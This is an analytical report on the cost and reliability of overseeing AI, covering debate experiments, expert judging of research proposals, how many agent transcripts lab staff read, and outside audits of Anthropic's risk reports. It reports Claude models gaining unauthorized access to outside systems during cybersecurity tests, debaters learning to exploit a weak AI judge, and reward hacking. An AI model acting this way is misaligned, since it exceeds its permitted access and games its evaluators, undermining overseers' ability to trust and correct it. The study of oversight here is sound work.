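*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. The study treats oversight as a contest between two AI models of different ability and rates both with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The models compete in four games: Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden opponents; a debate; a game in which one model hides a security flaw in code for the other to find; and a war game.

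Engels then considered nested oversight, in which trusted models oversee somewhat stronger ones, which become the trusted overseers of the next level. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated chance of success was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. In chess, a 400-point gap means the stronger player scores about ten times as many points as the weaker one. All the success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

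Smaller steps make each level easier but add more levels at which oversight can fail. If each level succeeded 90% of the time, all five levels in a five-level chain would succeed 59% of the time. The numbers apply to AI players in artificial games, so they are not a forecast for human judges, but they suggest that an oversight method that works today needs retesting with each stronger system, even if the judges are as good as before.

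### When an argument is easier to judge than the work

Critique and debate both assume that judging an argument about a piece of work is easier than judging the work. The story experiments were a favourable test of that assumption, because debaters had a text that the judge had not read, and a genuine quotation could settle many disputes in a few seconds. Even so, short debates in 2022 that gave people too little access to the text did not improve their accuracy, according to earlier research that Carro and colleagues review.

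Debate looks weaker when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because debaters who know no more than the judge can add only persuasion.

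The assumption is therefore best supported when a short passage, a calculation or a test can settle the question, but the judge lacks the time or skill to find that evidence. Some professional checking fits this description. For example, law students reviewed requests for default judgments faster and more accurately when a tool linked each recommendation to the case files. A debate about a visit note could work the same way if the judge had a recording of the visit, but it could not reveal a swollen gland that the physician felt and never mentioned.

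A dishonest debater can also make the decisive point hard to find. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the bad step. A judge who checks ten steps at random has only a 10% chance of including it. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate that is meant to reduce it, but a theoretical guarantee does not show how well a tired person will apply the rules.

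In most debate experiments, each side is right half of the time, whereas real AI output is usually correct. *Confirmation bias* tested simple oversight methods on people who knew the model was usually right. The methods gave no overall advantage, though showing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In ordinary use, people would have to read both arguments for many answers to benefit on one.

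Training adds another difficulty because it rewards debaters for convincing the judge. Among the recent studies that Carro and colleagues review, one found that training with a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted, compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. The second result is encouraging, but it does not establish that debaters would stay honest with a human judge whose mistakes are predictable.

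### Judging research proposals

Research proposals contain few claims that a quotation or a test can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge such proposals. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated 135 proposals that an AI model had written. Four of them rated each proposal alone, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them.

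Before the discussions, researchers' preferences agreed with their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements in which the researcher was highly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

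Baig and colleagues set aside 90 hours of expert time for those 92 labels, or about an hour for every pair in the benchmark. Four researchers worked on each of nine batches of 15 proposals, with 90 minutes for rating and 60 for discussion. That gave each researcher only about ten minutes per proposal, and a reader in an online discussion of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

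More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues analyzed transcripts of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text, and 9% to ignorance of earlier work. Careful reading could resolve most of these. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Training a model on the ten researchers' labels would teach it their views on such questions, and ten people are too few to represent the field.

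The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. Every other model's score could be explained by chance. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18, in which both answered the same prompt. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, although the rubric told them not to. This suggests that part of the gap between models and experts comes from a specific bias that developers could correct.

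The comparison also favours people, because the human labels came after a discussion while each model judged alone. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it would be fairer to describe the human side as pairs of researchers after discussion. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so the results are a poor guide to which model judges proposals best.

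Models do much better when an experiment can score their judgement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose and interpreted experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of at least two human experts per problem with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Each experiment ended in a measurable result, so nobody had to decide whether the model's ideas looked promising. A proposal to study how future AI systems might deceive their developers has no such score, so someone has to judge it before anyone knows whether it was right.

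## What the four fields imply for the cost and reliability of overseeing AI

The evidence from medicine, software and law bears on AI oversight through a short argument:

1. Overseeing an AI system rests in the end on some human judgements.
2. When the system does expert work, those judgements use up the time of people who are in short supply.
3. People find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, when drafts are fluent and when reviewers are overloaded.
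4. When output outgrows review capacity, organizations check less thoroughly or leave the checking to software.

If all this is true, a human check costs more and catches fewer errors than you would expect from seeing it in a procedure. It does not follow that human checks are useless, or that AI systems would be safer without them.

### Whether oversight still needs people

Software already makes most of the individual judgements. AI systems grade answers against rubrics and monitor other AI systems at work. But people wrote the rubrics and decided that the monitors were good enough to use, so automation leaves people with fewer judgements, each of which matters more.

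A company could also drop the remaining human checks. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the leading AI companies still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising and approving the work. The companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, already includes Claude's review of that assessment.

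Relying on human judgement is therefore partly a choice. A company that replaced its reviewers with software would save their time, but it would need some reason to trust the software. A person assessing that reason would still be making a difficult human judgement.

### Judgements that training can reuse

A reward model trained on expert judgements can score millions of answers, which spreads the cost of each judgement over all of them. In the *TASTE* study of research proposals, expert labels took about an hour each. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five people, which a large AI company can easily afford.

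Companies also collect far more feedback than that. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. If each exchange took a minute, they took 2.2 million hours in total, or a year's work for about 1,100 people. The figures don't show how many of these people were experts or how many exchanges ended in a judgement that the company used.

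A judgement that affects many outputs deserves more care, but the extra care is feasible. On Lijo's search curve, with the numbers from the invented visit note, making an error a million times as harmful adds only about 26 minutes to the optimal checking time. The curve assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, but another hour of reading won't help a rater who doesn't realize that a missing allergy matters.

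Reusing judgements therefore makes cost much less of a concern in training, but it makes the errors that experts consistently miss more damaging. The judgements also go out of date. Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as continuing maintenance. In their model, a fixed amount of human oversight keeps AI systems aligned only while the gap between what the systems can do and what people can afford to verify stays small enough. Oversight also failed more often in the games between AI models as the gap grew.

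Past judgements also cannot establish what an AI agent did in a new session. A model trained on them can flag the session as suspicious, but finding out what happened requires examining it, just as a physician has to check each new patient's note.

### How much people at AI companies read

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and *Risk Report* give figures on its oversight of them. Pistillo and colleagues used these documents for the figures given earlier, which were roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50.

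The table shows how many reviewers different amounts of reading would require, assuming each transcript takes 10 minutes and a reviewer reads 40 hours a week.

| What people read | Transcripts a week | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as many as now | 50 | 8 | 0.2 |
| One flag in 100 | 1,000 | 167 | 4 |
| Every flag | 100,000 | 16,667 | 417 |
| Every transcript | 50–100 million | 8–17 million | 208,000–417,000 |

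At present, the reading would take one person about a day a week. Reading every flag would take 417 people, or 556 if each could read carefully for only six hours a day.

Ten minutes per transcript is a guess, and it could be far too low or far too high. *Transect* (2026), in which Britain's AI Security Institute describes a tool for reading transcripts, notes that working out what happened in a long one can take significant time and specialist knowledge. AI summaries help, but they can be wrong, so the reviewer also has to check the original passages. At an hour per transcript, reading every flag would take 2,500 people. If most flags were false alarms that a reviewer could dismiss in a minute, it would take 42.

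Whether this would be worthwhile depends on what the flags contain. Suppose one flag in 1,000 points to a serious problem, and reviewers recognize 80% of these. At 10 minutes per flag, finding one problem would take 208 hours, or about five weeks of someone's work. That time would be well spent if the problem is an agent tampering with a safety test, but not if it is a minor breach of the rules. Recruiting reviewers could be harder than paying them, because the people best able to follow an AI research agent's work are researchers with work of their own.

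According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions were sent for review. At Anthropic, people read between one in two million and one in a million transcripts from its most-used internal platform. The two shares are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's counts sessions sent for review, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read and covers only one platform.

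Human review takes time to begin as well as to carry out. Anthropic reports that it almost always happens within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. OpenAI was much faster in one disclosed incident. Its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, an employee began investigating about three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A sudden surge of flags would be harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reading them at 50 a week would take almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

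### Whether AI help can keep up

AI may reduce the resources needed for checking faster than the volume of work grows. At Anthropic it already has, if only human time is counted. Checking 50 transcripts a week at 10 minutes each takes 500 minutes, or less than a thousandth of a second per transcript when spread over at least 50 million transcripts.

AI can also search more text than people could practically read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At 10 minutes per transcript, that review would have taken about 770 people a full year.

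So human checking need not become unaffordable as output grows. But when people read one transcript in a million, the detection rate of the whole system depends almost entirely on the AI monitors. A person who reads the final 50 can dismiss false alarms and decide what to do about real problems, but checks very little of what the agents did. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a detection rate for its human reviewers.

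The software company that doubled its output made a similar trade when it handed much of its code review to AI, and it had no count of the errors that got through. The Swedish mammography trial also cut the number of human readings, but the researchers followed the women for two years and showed that screening had not become less reliable. Reducing human review is reasonable when someone measures the effect on reliability.

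### How well the evidence on attention carries over

The evidence is not equally strong for all three conditions that lower the detection rate. Experiments have shown directly that people, including radiologists reading mammograms in a working clinic, miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect of fluent drafts is more of an inference, because the experiment in which physicians missed most of the faulty replies to patients did not compare fluent replies with clumsy ones. As for overloaded reviewers, many programmers say they review less thoroughly than they want to, and their company's records show more silent approvals, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

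Filtering can also keep people from having to look for rare targets. Suppose one transcript in a million contains a serious problem, which would mean 50 to 100 a week at Anthropic, and the monitors flag nearly all of them. Only one in 1,000 to 2,000 of the 100,000 flags would be serious, so someone reading every flag would find real problems even less often than a radiologist finds breast cancer in screening. If further filtering narrowed the flags to 50, including ten real problems, reviewers would have good reason to stay alert.

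The prevalence effect therefore gives little reason to doubt the people who read the final pile. It is more of a concern when someone checks the filters by reading a sample of the rejected transcripts, because almost all of those will be harmless.

### When the AI is better than the person checking it

On some tasks, AI does better than the expert who would check it. In the trial with written medical cases, GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians, even those who could consult it. Suppose a newer system diagnoses 80% of a hospital's hardest cases correctly, and the physician who checks it would get 40% right without it.

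A physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 80% to 40%. If the two made mistakes independently, the physician would be right and the system wrong in 8% of cases, so even perfect judgment about when to overrule the system could raise accuracy only to 88%. If the physician corrected all of those cases but also overturned more than a tenth of the system's correct diagnoses, accuracy would fall below 80%.

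This is a strong objection to asking a generalist to diagnose every case again, but some expert work remains. The system in the example is wrong in one case in five, and a specialist or a further test might catch some of those mistakes. Measuring such a system's accuracy also requires cases whose correct diagnoses are known, so a hospital that relied on it would need experts to confirm diagnoses in a sample of its own patients, and to do so again when the system changed. Written cases also leave out the physical examination.

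A high score on diagnosis does not show whether a system is trustworthy in other ways. A developer who wants to know whether an AI is doing its best on safety research has no list of confirmed answers to check its work against. If the AI is also more capable than the developer, its work is even harder for the developer to judge.

### Where the comparison with the professions breaks down

Errors in visit notes and briefs are mostly accidents. An AI scribe that leaves out an allergy has not learned which omissions physicians overlook, unless its vendor trains it on their corrections. Training a model on human approval, however, removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they miss.

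Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors. Half are of a kind that reviewers catch 80% of the time, such as contradictions, and half are of a kind they catch 20% of the time, such as plausible omissions. Each round of training eliminates the errors reviewers caught.

| Stage | Errors that are easy to spot | Errors that are hard to spot | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% |
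| After one round | 10 | 40 | 32% |
| After two rounds | 2 | 32 | 24% |

Training has removed two thirds of the errors. But the reviewers, who are as careful as before, now catch a quarter of the remaining errors, whereas they caught half of all errors before training. A developer who measured their detection rate before training would be too confident in them afterwards. This can happen without the model having any aim of its own.

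Training may also teach a model to seek the grader's approval, as when debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. That result is only indirect evidence about human graders. The nearest equivalent in the professions is an author who wants an approval more than a review, but that author hasn't practised against the same reviewer thousands of times.

The professions also find out about many of their mistakes, because patients come back, opposing lawyers look up cases, and programs crash. Overseers of AI get less of this feedback. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will work against human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra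 therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, since companies seldom make claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove.

Some errors do come to light. In the case of the false diabetes diagnosis, the patient received a puzzling invitation and a nurse questioned it. An AI company may have to discover the harm itself, which can take months. Anthropic's search of its records concerned four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One dated from January 2026, and the company identified it in August and then notified the people affected.

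In other respects, overseers of AI are better off than hospitals. They can give a model the same task a thousand times, plant known errors without endangering a patient, and correct every copy of a model at once. They could therefore measure how often their reviewers catch errors more easily than a hospital can. US clinical laboratories already have to test samples without being told the results, which the regulator knows, and Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for people who review AI activity.

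### Outside experts and a company's safety claims

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to check Anthropic's safety claims the way opposing counsel checks a brief. Anthropic issues a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, makes eight main claims and is nearly 60 pages long, excluding its appendix.

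In October, three METR researchers assessed that part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

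The outside experts agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found much of the support for it inadequate. Their main reason for agreeing will also weaken as the models improve. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of this risk from very low in February to low in August.

The review appeared on October 20, more than nine weeks after the report and about three months after the date its verdict covered. By then the next report could have been less than a month away. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the models now change more during a three-month delay than they used to.

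A more thorough check took more time and access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's resulting *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from automated research were low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

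Other experts cannot fully repeat that check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence behind them.

There is some reason to trust METR's October review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. Its May review of an earlier report (METR, 2026) concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

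METR depends on donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Donors therefore help pay for checking a company that is preparing to go public. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They will see more than METR's reviewers saw in October, but each organization will still need enough qualified people to examine the material.
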